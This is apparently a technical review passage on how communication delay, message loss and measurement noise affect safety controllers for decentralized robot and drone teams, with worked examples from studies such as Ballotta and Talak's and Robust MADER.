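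Bresch-Pietri and Del Vecchio analyse such disagreements between two agents in *Estimation for decentralized safety control under communication delay and measurement uncertainty*. Their control rule takes a set of states that the pair might be in and returns a list of allowed actions for each agent. Any combination of allowed actions is safe if both agents use the same set. With delays, each agent knows its own state but only a range of possible states for the other, so the two sets differ. An agent can't reconstruct the other's set because it doesn't know which messages the other has received. Even if both sets contain the true state, the resulting pair of actions can be unsafe. Using the newest message can also reduce safety, because it is rarely the same for both agents.

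Some safety filters for robot teams use a split of this kind. In *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026) simulated drones whose filters give the one nearer the goal a larger share of the permitted closing speed, up to 75%, while the one behind yields. The two shares total 100% when positions are exact. With old data, each drone's filter can treat its own drone as the one in front, and the shares can then total up to 150%.

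Designers can avoid this problem by fixing the shares in advance. In *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019), either all robots know the shares beforehand or each pair agrees on them by message, but the second option makes the shares themselves vulnerable to delay. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) still divides every pairwise constraint by a responsibility share, and *R3R* (2025), which promises collision avoidance for all future time, assumes that neighbours can exchange any amount of information instantaneously.

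### Why age matters more than latency

Unlike network latency, the age of information also counts the wait for the next message, which can be much longer than the travel time. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, give a formula for the average age just before a newer message arrives:

peak age = Y + T

where Y is the average interval between messages and T is their average travel time. With regular messages and a constant travel time, the average age is T + Y/2.

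A radio link that delivers each message in 10 ms but carries only two messages per second has a peak age of 0.51 s. A link that takes 100 ms but carries 50 messages per second has a peak age of 0.12 s. The first link's data get more than four times as old, even though its latency is a tenth of the second's. By the two-drone formula, the drones would have to start braking at an apparent gap of 2.34 m with the first link and 1.07 m with the second.

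At the same average rate, messages that arrive irregularly leave the controller with older data on average, because long gaps take up more of the time and let the data get older. Suppose a drone sends its state every 0.1 s and the channel loses half of the messages at random. One message then arrives every 0.2 s on average, and waiting for the next message adds 0.15 s to the data's average age. If messages arrived exactly every 0.2 s, waiting would add only 0.1 s.

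Sending messages less often can give the receiver fresher data. Yates and colleagues explain that when a source sends as fast as it can, messages queue up in the network and are already old when they arrive. Safety messages between cars, which share a radio channel with many other vehicles, partly motivated this research.

Age is only one factor in L·v·d, so some updates are worth more than others of the same age. *Age-of-Information vs. Value-of-Information Scheduling for Cellular Networked Control Systems* (2019) shows that when several control loops share a channel, allocating it by the value of each update led to smaller estimation errors than updating every loop regularly. *Relation between Value and Age of Information in Feedback Control* (2024) proves that this value generally depends on the estimation error, which in turn depends on age and other system variables.

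### Ballotta and Talak's experiment

Ballotta and Talak tested how delay affects a learned controller in a study first posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. In their simulation, ten disc-shaped robots with a radius of 0.05 cross a 3 × 3 square (the study gives no units) to reach randomly assigned goals. A simple controller steers each robot straight towards its goal, and a graph neural network adds a correction to avoid collisions. A second network, a learned CBF, shapes this correction only during training. Two robots collide if their centres come within 0.1 of each other. The safety rate is the share of test runs without a collision, with 100 runs per setting.

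When messages arrived instantly, robots that set their velocity directly had a safety rate of 100%, even with twenty of them in the same square. Car-like robots, which have to steer and accelerate, had a lower safety rate, but it stayed above 80%.

Ballotta and Talak then delayed each message by a random number of 0.03 s steps. The number of steps followed a Poisson distribution whose mean was a coefficient times the number of neighbours within a distance of 1. With nine neighbours and a coefficient of 0.5, the mean delay is 4.5 steps, or 0.135 s. In that time, two robots approaching each other at their top speed of 0.4 close the gap between them by about 0.11, which is more than the collision distance.

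That is the most crowded case. When ten robots are scattered at random over the square, each has only about two others in range on average, and the mean delay is little more than one step. Newer messages can also arrive before older ones, so if the delays are independent, the newest data in the most crowded case are about 3.5 steps old on average. The two robots still cover about 0.08 in that time.

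#### The predictor

To compensate for late messages, Ballotta and Talak gave each robot a predictor, a neural network with a memory for sequences. Every message contains the sender's state, its previous action and the time of sending. The receiver subtracts its own state and action at that time from the sender's, so that it compares values from the same moment. The predictor takes the sequence of these differences and their ages, and estimates the neighbour's current state relative to the robot. The controller uses this estimate in place of the true relative state.

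Ballotta and Talak report that the safety rate under delay was considerably higher with the predictor than with the original controller, which had trained on messages that arrived instantly. For the robots that set their velocity directly, part of the improvement may come from retraining, because the controller used with the predictor had also trained under delay. For the car-like robots, Ballotta and Talak trained the controller without delay and then trained only the predictor under delay, so that comparison better isolates the predictor's effect.

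The improvement was observed in experiments and is not guaranteed. Ballotta and Talak prove a theorem about distributed barrier functions, but it assumes that messages arrive instantly. The predictor can be wrong, and the method does not bound its error.

#### Why training everything together failed

Learning failed when Ballotta and Talak updated the method's three networks (the predictor, the barrier function and the controller) together. The predictor learns how the neighbours move, which depends on the controller, while the controller learns how to act on the predictions. If both change at once, each keeps adapting to outdated behaviour from the other.

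Alternating the updates solved the problem. For the robots that set their velocity directly, the algorithm updated the predictor ten times while the controller stayed fixed, then updated the controller and barrier function ten times while the predictor stayed fixed. Such difficulties are common. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, Alves Neto (2026) writes that naive training under delay often leads to slow convergence, oscillating behaviour and unsafe exploration.

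Training also worked better when the algorithm computed the barrier function's rate of change from the true states, which the simulator provides, than from the predicted ones. This is probably because small prediction errors have a large effect on a rate. If the error changes by 0.003 from one step to the next, dividing by the 0.03 s between steps gives an apparent speed of 0.1, a quarter of a robot's top speed.

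#### Car-like robots and crowds

For more complicated dynamics, Ballotta and Talak call prediction a serious bottleneck for safety. A car's future position depends on its heading, which can change quickly. If their limit on turning is in radians per second, a simulated car can turn by about 17° in one step and 86° in five. Training the controllers only on exact data may have added to the problem, because it didn't teach them to allow for prediction errors. Ballotta and Talak suggest that future predictors should also estimate their own uncertainty.

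Crowding causes a different problem. In this model, more neighbours mean longer delays, so adding robots to the same square can expose the predictor to delays it never saw in training. With a coefficient of 0.2, the controller coped with twice as many robots as in training, but with 0.5 and 0.8 the safety rate fell as the square filled up. The mean delays are consistent with this explanation. The controller in the 0.2 tests had trained with a coefficient of 0.5 and ten robots, so its mean delay in training could reach 4.5 steps. With twenty robots, the mean delay can reach at most 3.8 steps at a coefficient of 0.2, but 9.5 at 0.5.

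Long delays can also make a robot ignore a neighbour. Robots that set their velocity directly discard any message more than five steps old, and they leave a neighbour out of the calculation if they have nothing newer from it. If all ten robots are in range of one another and the delays are independent, a robot has no usable data about a given neighbour about 7% of the time at a coefficient of 0.5 and 55% of the time at 0.8.

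Delay also made it harder for the robots to finish their task. The learned correction rarely dropped to zero, so the robots settled slightly away from their goals, and the distance grew with the delay. Ballotta and Talak tried switching the correction off whenever the learned barrier function indicated that the robot was safe. The robots then almost always reached their goals, but the safety rate was lower, especially with long delays, because the decision to switch relied on predicted states.

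### A larger swarm on a shared radio channel

Mikołajczyk and colleagues give more detailed figures, though for a handwritten barrier filter rather than a learned one. Their simulated drones fly at up to 8 m/s through a gate 2.31 m wide. The drones take turns on one radio channel, with a slot of 5 ms each in the basic setting, so in a swarm of 100 each drone transmits once every half second. The model treats transmission as instantaneous, so the data's age comes entirely from waiting for the next turn.

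A larger swarm is also more crowded, which could cause collisions by itself. To separate the two effects, Mikołajczyk and colleagues kept the number of drones fixed and changed the length of the slots, and with it the time for a full round:

| Drones | Longest round without a collision | Share of drones that collided with a 250 ms round |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 175 ms | 7% |
| 50 | 125 ms | 48% |
| 100 | 125 ms | 95% |

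With the delay removed but the measurement noise kept, no drones collided, even in the swarm of 100, which is good evidence that the old data caused the collisions. Crowding made the effect worse. When the smaller swarms started as tightly packed as the largest one, the shares at 250 ms rose to 19% for 25 drones and 54% for 50.

The error bound from the start of this section gives a rough estimate of the limit. The filter keeps drones 0.70 m apart, and they collide at 0.30 m, so the position error can reach 0.40 m before a collision becomes possible. Dividing this by the relative speed gives the greatest safe age of the data. With a round of 200 ms, drones first touched at relative speeds of 4.0 to 5.1 m/s, which gives a tolerable age of 78 to 100 ms. The observed limits are higher because the data are as old as a full round only just before an update. But the simulation drew new measurement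 noise at every 10 ms step, whereas a real receiver keeps the same faulty reading until the next message. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues simulated 100 drones that kept each reading until the next message, the limit fell to between 75 and 100 ms.

The collisions barely reduced the rate at which drones reached the goal. With 100 drones and a round of half a second, every drone came within the collision distance of another, yet 3.67 drones per second reached the goal, compared with 3.69 without delay. One reason is that the simulator lets drones fly on after a collision, so the shares in the table are not forecasts of how many real drones would crash.

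Delay harms collision avoidance more than route choice, partly because the two parts of the controller use the data differently. A drone chooses a route using only the average density of the crowd around it, which changes little in half a second if the crowd moves together. But it needs the position of a particular neighbour to avoid a collision, and for close neighbours the typical position error from delay was 44 cm. A team can therefore perform well under delay without being safe.

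The experiment also supports Ballotta and Talak's case for prediction. With 50 drones and a round of 250 ms, a learned predictor reduced the share that collided from 48% to zero. The filter was the same in both cases, so retraining can't explain the difference. With 100 drones and a round of 500 ms, 9% still collided despite the predictor. With 50 drones and a round of 125 ms, where the old data had caused no collisions, the predictor's errors made 0.4% of the drones collide.

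## How can agents stay safe when messages are late or missing?

Ballotta and Talak's learned predictor reduced collisions under delay, but nothing limits how wrong its predictions can be. To guarantee that two drones never collide, a designer needs a fact that always holds, such as a longest possible delay or a path the neighbour has committed to. The available remedies rely on different facts, and some protect only the team's reward, not its safety.

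### Adding pending commands to the state

Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Markov property, which means that the present state and the agents' actions determine how likely each next state is. Delay breaks this property. Suppose a drone is 1 m from a wall and its commands take 0.1 s to have an effect. Its next movement depends on whether the command already on its way is to brake or to accelerate, but a policy that receives only position and speed can't distinguish the two cases.

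Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments*, restored the Markov property by adding the pending commands to the state. The possible states of their Delay-Aware Markov Game are

S × A₁^k₁ × … × A_N^k_N

where S is the original set of states, A_i is the set of actions of agent i, and k_i is the number of steps before its commands take effect. Each agent has a queue of k_i commands. At every step it observes its surroundings and its own queue and adds a new command at the back, while the simulator carries out the command at the front. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy produces the same states and rewards, with the same probabilities, in this game as in the original game with delay. Engineers can therefore use standard training algorithms.

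The drawback is that the state grows with the delay. If an agent chooses between five actions and its delay is four steps, its queue can hold 5⁴ = 625 different action sequences. For four such agents, there are about 150 billion combinations for every original state. A neural network doesn't have to list them all, but its input gets longer and it needs more training data. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an algorithm that ignored the delay did slightly better than the delay-aware one for delays below 0.2 s.

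A recurrent network keeps its input from growing by compressing the past into a fixed-size memory. Alves Neto explains that these networks are harder to train because the algorithm has to connect a reward to events that happened long before it.

Chen and colleagues treat late observations as the same mathematical problem as late commands. This works for a single agent, which knows its own past commands. In a team, the training algorithm can read every agent's command queue, but each agent's trained policy receives only its own. Each agent therefore still has to guess what its neighbours are about to do, even though the Markov property holds for the team as a whole.

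In a simulated test, four cars approached a junction without traffic lights from four directions, starting at 10 m/s, and all had to turn left. The total delay was 0.4 or 0.8 s. Almost all of this represented slow sensors, engines and brakes, since Chen and colleagues put the average radio delay at about 1 ms. The delay-aware cars completed the turn without crashing at both delays. At 0.8 s, cars trained without delay-awareness succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs. But a collision in this test only lowers the reward, and the method has no safety constraint, so it doesn't rule out crashes in other situations.

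### Deciding whether an old message is worth using

An old message can be better than none and still lead to a worse decision than a current one. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, measure both effects. The communication gain is the future reward that agent i can expect if it uses messages from agent j, minus what it can expect without any messages. The delay cost compares how likely agent i is to choose each action with current information and with the old message:

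delay cost = D_KL(action probabilities with current information ‖ action probabilities with the old message)

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical. The score of a message is

score = communication gain − λ × delay cost

where λ sets how heavily the delay counts.

For example, suppose a drone would brake with a probability of 90% if its information were current, but the old message lowers this to 50%. The delay cost is then

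0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

With λ = 1, the message is worth using if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.37.

During training, the algorithm has the current information it needs to calculate these scores. A network learns to predict them from the agent's local information, and the agent requests messages only from teammates with a positive predicted score. The sender also includes a forecast of its next observations, so that the message is less out of date when it arrives. This forecast contributed more to performance than any other component in a navigation task. In a pursuit task, forecasting five steps ahead, equal to the longest delay, worked best. Forecasting ten steps ahead did worse, probably because prediction errors accumulated.

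Gao and colleagues delayed every message by one to five steps and compared their method with seven others. On two maps of the combat game StarCraft, they measured how often the team won:

| Map and delays | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| First map, mildest delays | 88% | 63% |
| First map, most severe delays | 63% | 49% |
| Second map, mildest delays | 92% | 66% |
| Second map, most severe delays | 73% | 45% |

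In the navigation task, teams trained only on the mildest delays earned an average reward of −1.93 under the most severe delays, almost as good as the −1.89 earned by teams trained for those delays.

None of these figures measures safety, and the delay cost is a poor proxy for it. Suppose an old message lowers a drone's probability of braking from 99.9% to 98%. The drone then fails to brake in one case out of 50 instead of one in 1,000, but the delay cost is only 0.016. Gao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the reward that can be lost to delay, but it is of little practical use. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the limit is lower than the largest possible loss only when the delay cost averages less than about 0.0002.

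A safety filter may also need messages that this method would not request. A message that is too old to improve the reward still limits where the neighbour can be now. A drone with a top speed of 1 m/s must be within 30 cm of where it was 0.3 s ago, which may be enough to rule out a collision.

### Checking a plan before committing to it

Robust MADER is a planner for drones that involves no learning, and it shows what designers can prove about late messages. Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, extended an earlier planner, MADER, whose guarantee assumes instant messages. In both, each drone broadcasts its planned trajectory, meaning its future path with a time for every point. The drones plan whenever they like, without waiting for one another. In Robust MADER, a drone changes its trajectory in five steps:

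1. It computes a new trajectory that avoids every trajectory it has received, and keeps flying the old one in the meantime.
2. It checks the new trajectory against messages that arrived during the computation. If there is a conflict, it starts again.
3. It broadcasts the new trajectory as a proposal. The other drones now have to avoid both the old trajectory and the proposed one.
4. It waits for a fixed time, called the delay check, and compares its proposal with every trajectory that arrives. If it finds a conflict, it drops the proposal and stays on the old trajectory.
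5. If the time runs out without a conflict, it switches to the new trajectory and announces this.

Kondo and colleagues prove that the trajectories never collide if no message takes longer than the delay check. The proof covers twelve cases, depending on when one drone publishes and when the other receives, but one example shows the basic reason. Suppose the delay check lasts 100 ms and no message takes longer than 80 ms. Drone A publishes a proposal at time zero, and drone B publishes a conflicting one 30 ms later. A's proposal reaches B by 80 ms, and B can't commit until its own delay check ends at 130 ms. Whichever drone publishes second therefore always detects the conflict before it can commit.

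If messages can take 150 ms, the proof no longer holds. A commits after 100 ms and B after 130 ms, before either receives the other's proposal, so both fly conflicting trajectories. The designer must therefore know the maximum delay in advance. The proof also covers only the planned trajectories, not deviations from them. In the flight tests, each drone planned with a box around it, usually 0.8 m wide, which left some room for deviations.

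#### Simulations

In the simulations, ten drones started on a circle and swapped places with the drones opposite. Kondo and colleagues ran this 100 times for each added delay and always set the delay check 75 ms longer than that delay:

| Added delay | Runs without a collision, MADER | Runs without a collision, Robust MADER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 95% | 100% |
| 50 ms | 92% | 100% |
| 100 ms | 87% | 100% |
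| 200 ms | 72% | 100% |
| 300 ms | 70% | 100% |

MADER had collisions even with no added delay, because the computer that ran the simulation didn't deliver messages instantly.

The extra checks slow the drones down. In another simulation, with ten moving obstacles and a delay of 50 ms, the average journey took 15.8 s with Robust MADER and 10.5 s with MADER. In about 1% of runs at the two shortest delays, the drones also blocked one another permanently. Step 2 isn't necessary for safety, but without it the drones stopped more often and took longer to arrive, because they published proposals that others had to avoid unnecessarily.

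#### Flights

Kondo and colleagues also made 22 flights with real drones, 17 of them with Robust MADER. Ten flights used six drones and a central router. The researchers detected seven potential collisions in the five of these flights with MADER and none in the five with Robust MADER. The drones with Robust MADER stood still for 7 to 12 s of each one-minute flight, compared with 1 to 4 s for MADER.

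In the other twelve flights, the drones sent messages directly to one another and reached up to 5.8 m/s. The average delay in a flight with six drones was about 50 ms, but the longest was 483 ms. The delay check lasted only 50 ms, so delays violated the proof's condition about a quarter of the time. No drones collided, but these flights don't confirm the guarantee, because it didn't apply. A late message causes a collision only if two drones propose conflicting trajectories at almost the same time.

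A half-second delay check would have covered every message in that flight. But each drone would have had to wait half a second before every change of course, and at 5.8 m/s it travels 2.9 m in that time. When long delays are rare, the designer has to either slow the whole team down to cover them or accept that the proof sometimes doesn't apply.

### Barrier functions that allow for delay

The delay is easier to handle if it affects only the agent's own commands. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) considers a single robot whose commands take effect after a known number of control steps. The controller stores the commands that have not yet taken effect. From these and the equations of motion, it calculates the state the robot will be in when a new command takes effect, and applies the barrier condition to that state. The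 new command still enters the condition linearly, so a computer can find the command as quickly as it could without the delay.

Singletary and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the safe set if the model is accurate. The guarantee still holds if the prediction can be wrong by a known amount, provided the barrier condition leaves a margin for errors of that size. The robot must also start in a state where it remains safe until the first command takes effect.

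In one simulation, a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing robot, had to stay within 0.5 m of a fixed point. With an ordinary barrier function, a 30 ms delay was enough to make it leave this area. The version with a margin for errors kept it inside.

#### Why a neighbour is harder to predict

A drone can't use the same calculation for its neighbour because it doesn't know the neighbour's pending commands. In the head-on example with data 0.1 s old, it therefore had to allow for a neighbour that had been accelerating and needed 0.47 m to stop. If the neighbour had in fact been braking, 0.25 m would have been enough.

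The neighbour could remove this uncertainty by including its pending commands in every message. If the commands take 0.1 s to act and the message takes 0.1 s to arrive, the receiver can calculate the neighbour's present state as accurately as the neighbour can. Robust MADER does something similar over a longer period. Each drone announces its whole trajectory and follows it until it has announced a new one.

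#### Assuming the worst about the neighbour

Without such information, a robot can assume that its neighbour has moved in the most dangerous direction since the last message. Capelli and colleagues use this idea to keep a team's radio network connected. Each robot replaces the distance d to another robot with

d + 2·v_max·(τ + κ)

where v_max is the top speed, τ is the delay, and κ is an extra time that they adjusted by hand to cover other errors. The factor of two is there because both robots may have moved apart. In their hardware tests, with a top speed of 0.2 m/s, a delay of 0.3 s and κ = 0.05 s, this adds 14 cm to every distance. The radio range in these tests was 1 m. For collision avoidance, the robot would have to subtract the possible movement instead, because the danger is then that the two have moved closer.

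The correction worked well when all robots had the same delay. Capelli and colleagues simulated eight combinations of team size, connectivity threshold and constant delay, with 20 runs each, and connectivity never fell below the threshold. In eight further combinations, the robots had different random delays up to the same maximum, and the lowest connectivity was below the threshold in every combination. In the worst case, it fell to 0.075 when the threshold was 0.1, although the network stayed connected. The robots probably disagreed about the state of the network, and adding distance doesn't correct for that. Capelli and colleagues call their method a heuristic and don't prove that it works.

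It also makes the robots more cautious. When three real robots spread out to observe as large an area as possible, they covered on average 13% less than the connectivity threshold would have allowed.

| Remedy | How it works | What it must know in advance | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-aware learning (Chen and colleagues) | Adds pending commands to the state | Each agent's delay | Reward |
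| Choice of messages (Gao and colleagues) | Requests a message if its predicted gain exceeds its cost | The longest delay, and that every message arrives | Reward |
| Delay check (Kondo and colleagues) | Holds each plan back until conflicting plans must have arrived | The longest delay | Safety, with proof |
| Prediction over the robot's own delay (Singletary and colleagues) | Applies the barrier condition to the future state | The exact delay, and an accurate model or a limit on its error | Safety, with proof |
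| Worst-case distance (Capelli and colleagues) | Assumes the most dangerous movement since the last message | The delay and the top speed | Connectivity, without proof |

### When messages never arrive

A proof that assumes a maximum message delay no longer applies if a message never arrives. Kondo and colleagues say that Robust MADER doesn't handle a complete loss of communication. Gao and colleagues assume that every message arrives, and Capelli and colleagues leave lost messages to future work.

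Repeating messages helps but doesn't restore the bound on delay. Suppose twenty drones each send every other drone ten messages per second, and each message has a 20% chance of being lost. Five losses in a row are rare on any one link, but the team has 380 links. If losses are independent, a run of five or more begins on one of them about once per second. A delay check that allows for only four losses in a row would therefore fail about that often.

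Robust MADER is vulnerable to lost messages because a drone commits to its plan if it receives nothing during the delay check. The drone can't tell whether the others found no conflict or its radio has failed. A designer could instead let a drone commit only after every neighbour has confirmed that it received the proposal and found no conflict. A lost message would then keep the drone on its old trajectory instead of causing a conflict. This rule wouldn't require a maximum delay, but one drone with a broken radio could stop all its neighbours from changing course.

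One of the flight tests shows that a one-way communication failure can be harmless. In three of the flights, a hardware fault prevented one of the six drones from publishing its trajectory. That drone still received the others' trajectories and avoided them, and no drones collided. Two drones with this fault would not have received each other's trajectories.

According to Kondo and colleagues, AsyncBVC, a planner from 2022, guarantees safety when messages are delayed or lost, however long the delay. It restricts new trajectories with planes that separated the drones in the past, so a drone stays on its own side even if it receives no new messages. This can rule out many good routes, and the guarantee covers only the discrete times at which the planner checks its trajectories.

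#### Continuing with the last plan

A drone that stops receiving messages can continue with its last plan for a while. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026) tested this with a learned policy. Each robot senses only its nearest neighbour and learns what to put in its messages. The policy uses flow matching, in which a neural network gradually turns random numbers into an output, here a short sequence of speeds and heading changes. The robot carries out the first command, then plans again, starting from the rest of the old sequence. If no message arrives, the old plan still reflects earlier messages, and the robot can adjust it using its own sensors.

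With four simulated robots and working communication, 3% collided and the rest reached their goals. Without communication, 69% collided, compared with 38% under a simpler policy that had never used messages. This suggests that a policy designed to rely on messages can be a poor choice when there are none. With eight robots, however, the two policies had similar collision rates, 47% and 52%.

Koirala and Campbell also switched off communication for part of each run, although the policy had trained only with working communication. In the illustrated runs, all four robots reached their goals when messages were missing 75% of the time, but only one did at 95%. Over 50 random runs per setting, the success rate fell gradually as more messages went missing. These success counts don't show how many of the failures were collisions.

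The difficulty of a test depends on when messages are lost as well as how many. If three of every four messages are lost at regular intervals, the robot's information is never more than a few steps old. A single outage of the same total length leaves the robot without new information for most of the journey, and its old plan soon becomes useless. The policy also has no safety filter to correct a bad plan.

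#### Local sensing

A drone knows less about its neighbour the longer it goes without a message. If both fly at no more than 1 m/s, the distance from the neighbour's last reported position at which the drone must start braking grows by a metre for every second without a message. In a small hall, the neighbour could soon be at any point in the room.

Onboard sensors stop this growth because they provide new data without a radio. But a drone must detect its neighbour before it has to brake. With a sensing range of 3 m, about that of Gadipudi and colleagues' message-free policy, the head-on drones flying at 1 m/s each would detect each other well before the gap shrinks to 0.8 m, when they have to start braking. At 3 m/s each, they would detect each other too late, because they have to start braking at a gap of 4.8 m. A drone that falls back on such a sensor must therefore slow to about 2.3 m/s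 before another drone comes within range.

#### Stopping

Some vehicles can't stop safely when messages are late or missing, even though stopping seems to be the safest response. A fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, and if a car stops on a motorway, the car behind may hit it.

Stopping can also be dangerous for drones that can hover, if other drones' plans rely on them to keep moving. Suppose drone A has announced that it will pass a certain point in two seconds, and drone B plans to pass the same point a second later. A's radio then fails, and A stops at that point. B is still following a plan based on the old announcement, so it flies into A unless its own sensors detect A in time. Here, A would have been safer continuing as announced.

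A planner can avoid this problem by ending every announced trajectory with the drone at rest in a place that the others have agreed to leave free. A drone that loses contact follows its last announced trajectory to the end and waits there, so its neighbours already know where it will be. This keeps the team safe until contact returns, however long that takes, provided all the neighbours received the announcement and the drone can hold its position. However, the drone may never reach its goal, and it may block the others.

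## How does measurement noise affect collision avoidance?

A drone that relies on its own sensors doesn't need messages, but its measurements contain errors, so its controller works with an estimate x̂ of the joint state instead of the true state x. In Mikołajczyk and colleagues' simulated swarms, noise alone caused no collisions, probably because the filter's safety margin absorbed it. Without such a margin, estimation errors can make a safe controller unsafe in several ways.

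In the simplest case, measurement noise makes a distance reading wrong. If a drone measures a gap of 0.80 m when the true gap is 0.75 m, it starts to brake 5 cm too late. Averaging several readings reduces the scatter, but the average includes older data.

A barrier function also depends on directions and speeds, so its rate of change can be wrong even if the measured distance is right. Suppose a drone flies past a post at 1 m/s and its measurement of the direction to the post is off by 10°. It may then approach the post at 0.17 m/s while its filter calculates a constant distance. Speeds calculated from successive positions are especially unreliable.

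Noise can also change which neighbours enter the calculation. A neighbour exactly at the limit of the sensing radius appears inside it in about half of the readings. The barrier value can jump each time the neighbour appears or disappears, except in networks such as GCBF+ that give distant neighbours almost no influence. Even GCBF+ doesn't help if a sensor misses a close neighbour, for example because another drone hides it.

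Noisy measurements may be unlike anything in the network's training data. In a simulator without noise, a neighbour's position always changes as its velocity implies. But if position measurements scatter by 5 cm and the time step is 0.03 s, a hovering neighbour seems to jump around at more than 2 m/s. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that even small changes to the state can lead to drastically different actions. Adding noise during training gives the network examples of such inputs.

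### From one pair to a whole team

Some errors cancel out between two drones because only their relative position matters. If a satellite positioning error b shifts both of them by the same amount, then

(p_i + b) − (p_j + b) = p_i − p_j

and the measured gap is still correct. The shift remains a problem for avoiding walls, which don't move with it.

When two drones' position errors are independent, the measured gap between the drones is noisier than either position. If each error along the line between them has a standard deviation of σ, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of √(σ² + σ²) = √2·σ, or about 7 cm when σ = 5 cm. The worst-case error doubles, so if each position can be wrong by up to 5 cm, the gap can be wrong by up to 10 cm.

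Larger teams have more pairs that could collide. Suppose each pair has a 0.1% chance of colliding during a flight. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − 0.999⁴⁵ ≈ 4.4%.

For twenty drones, which form 190 pairs, the risk of a collision is about 17%. This calculation assumes that every pair has the same chance of meeting. In a large space, each drone meets only a few others, so the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of drones.

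Collisions between different pairs of drones may be correlated even if the sensor errors are independent. *SIGMA* (Li, 2026) added independent noise to the observations of simulated soldiers in the game StarCraft II and measured how much it changed each soldier's estimate of the value of its actions. On one map, these changes had an average correlation of 0.31 between soldiers in the same group and 0.08 between soldiers in different groups. If drone collisions cluster in the same way, the same number of collisions is concentrated in fewer flights. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one collision among ten drones is at most 45 × 0.1% = 4.5%.

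To cut this chance to 0.1% for the whole team, the designer has to reduce the risk per pair to about 0.002%. If a collision occurs when the error in the gap exceeds the safety margin, and the error is normally distributed, the margin has to grow from 3.1 to 4.1 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 7 cm, this adds only 7 cm. But extreme errors are often more common than in a normal distribution, for example when satellite signals reflect off buildings, and the margin may then have to be much larger.

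### The two drones with noisy data

With exact data, the head-on drones, which fly at 1 m/s each, must start braking at a gap of 0.80 m. Now suppose that a drone's measurement of the gap can be wrong by up to 0.05 m, and its measurement of the neighbour's speed by up to 0.1 m/s. The neighbour may then be flying at 1.1 m/s and need 1.1² / (2 × 2) = 0.30 m to stop. The drone must start braking when the measured gap is

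0.3 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.90 m.

If an agent waits to brake until the measured gap to its neighbour is 0.80 m, the two may stop only 0.20 m apart, even if the neighbour starts to brake at the same moment.

Each error adds about 5 cm in this example. The speed error matters more at higher speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If both drones fly at 5 m/s, the same speed error adds 25 cm, while the position error still adds 5 cm.

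### Measurement-robust barrier functions

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build an allowance for measurement errors into the barrier condition itself. They consider a robot whose command u enters the equations of motion linearly. The barrier condition can then be written as

A(x) + B(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

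where A is the rate at which h changes without a command, and B describes how the command affects that rate. The controller doesn't know x, only that x lies within a distance ε of the estimate x̂.

Suppose that A, B and α(h) change by at most L_A, L_B and L_α for each unit of distance between two states. Replacing x̂ with x then changes the left-hand side by at most

ε(L_A + L_α + L_B‖u‖).

The size of the command, ‖u‖, appears here because the command multiplies any error in B. The original condition therefore holds at the true state if the controller chooses a command for which

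A(x̂) + B(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_A + L_α + L_B‖u‖).

Dean and colleagues call h a measurement-robust CBF if there is always a command that satisfies the condition with some margin. They prove that a controller keeps the robot in the original safe set if its commands always satisfy the condition and it responds without sudden jumps.

For example, suppose a drone whose control input u is its velocity must stay 0.3 m away from a post, and its position estimate can be wrong by 5 cm. If α(h) equals h per second, the right-hand side is about 0.05 + 0.17‖u‖ in metres per second. The first term allows for error in the estimated distance to the post, and the second for error in the estimated direction. At an estimated distance of 0.4 m, an ordinary filter would let the drone approach the post at up to 0.1 m/s. Under the new condition, a drone flying past at 1 m/s must already be moving away from the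 post at 0.12 m/s, while one flying at 0.2 m/s may still approach it slowly.

If errors are too large, the condition may have no solution, because a stronger command then uses up more of the margin than it gains. Dean and colleagues show that a solution exists if

ε < max{‖B(x̂)‖ / L_B, (A(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (L_A + L_α)}.

In the example with the post, this allows errors of up to 30 cm. For the barrier function that includes the braking distance, however, no finite constants cover the whole safe set, because its square root becomes infinitely steep as the gap approaches 0.3 m.

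Dean and colleagues tested their robust filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. When the measured tilt angle had a constant error of 0.2, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one. The result was the same when a program trained on 800 labelled images estimated the tilt from camera images. The largest error with the robust filter in that run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly apply. Dean and colleagues also estimated the constants by sampling states on a grid, which can miss places where the functions are steeper.

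The theorem covers a single robot, but the same reasoning should work for two robots that each take half of a shared barrier condition. If each robot satisfies its half for every state within ε of its own estimate, both halves hold at the true state and add up to the full condition. The robots' estimates can therefore differ, as long as ε reliably bounds their errors and each robot has a command that satisfies its half for all those states.

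### Less cautious filters from 2026

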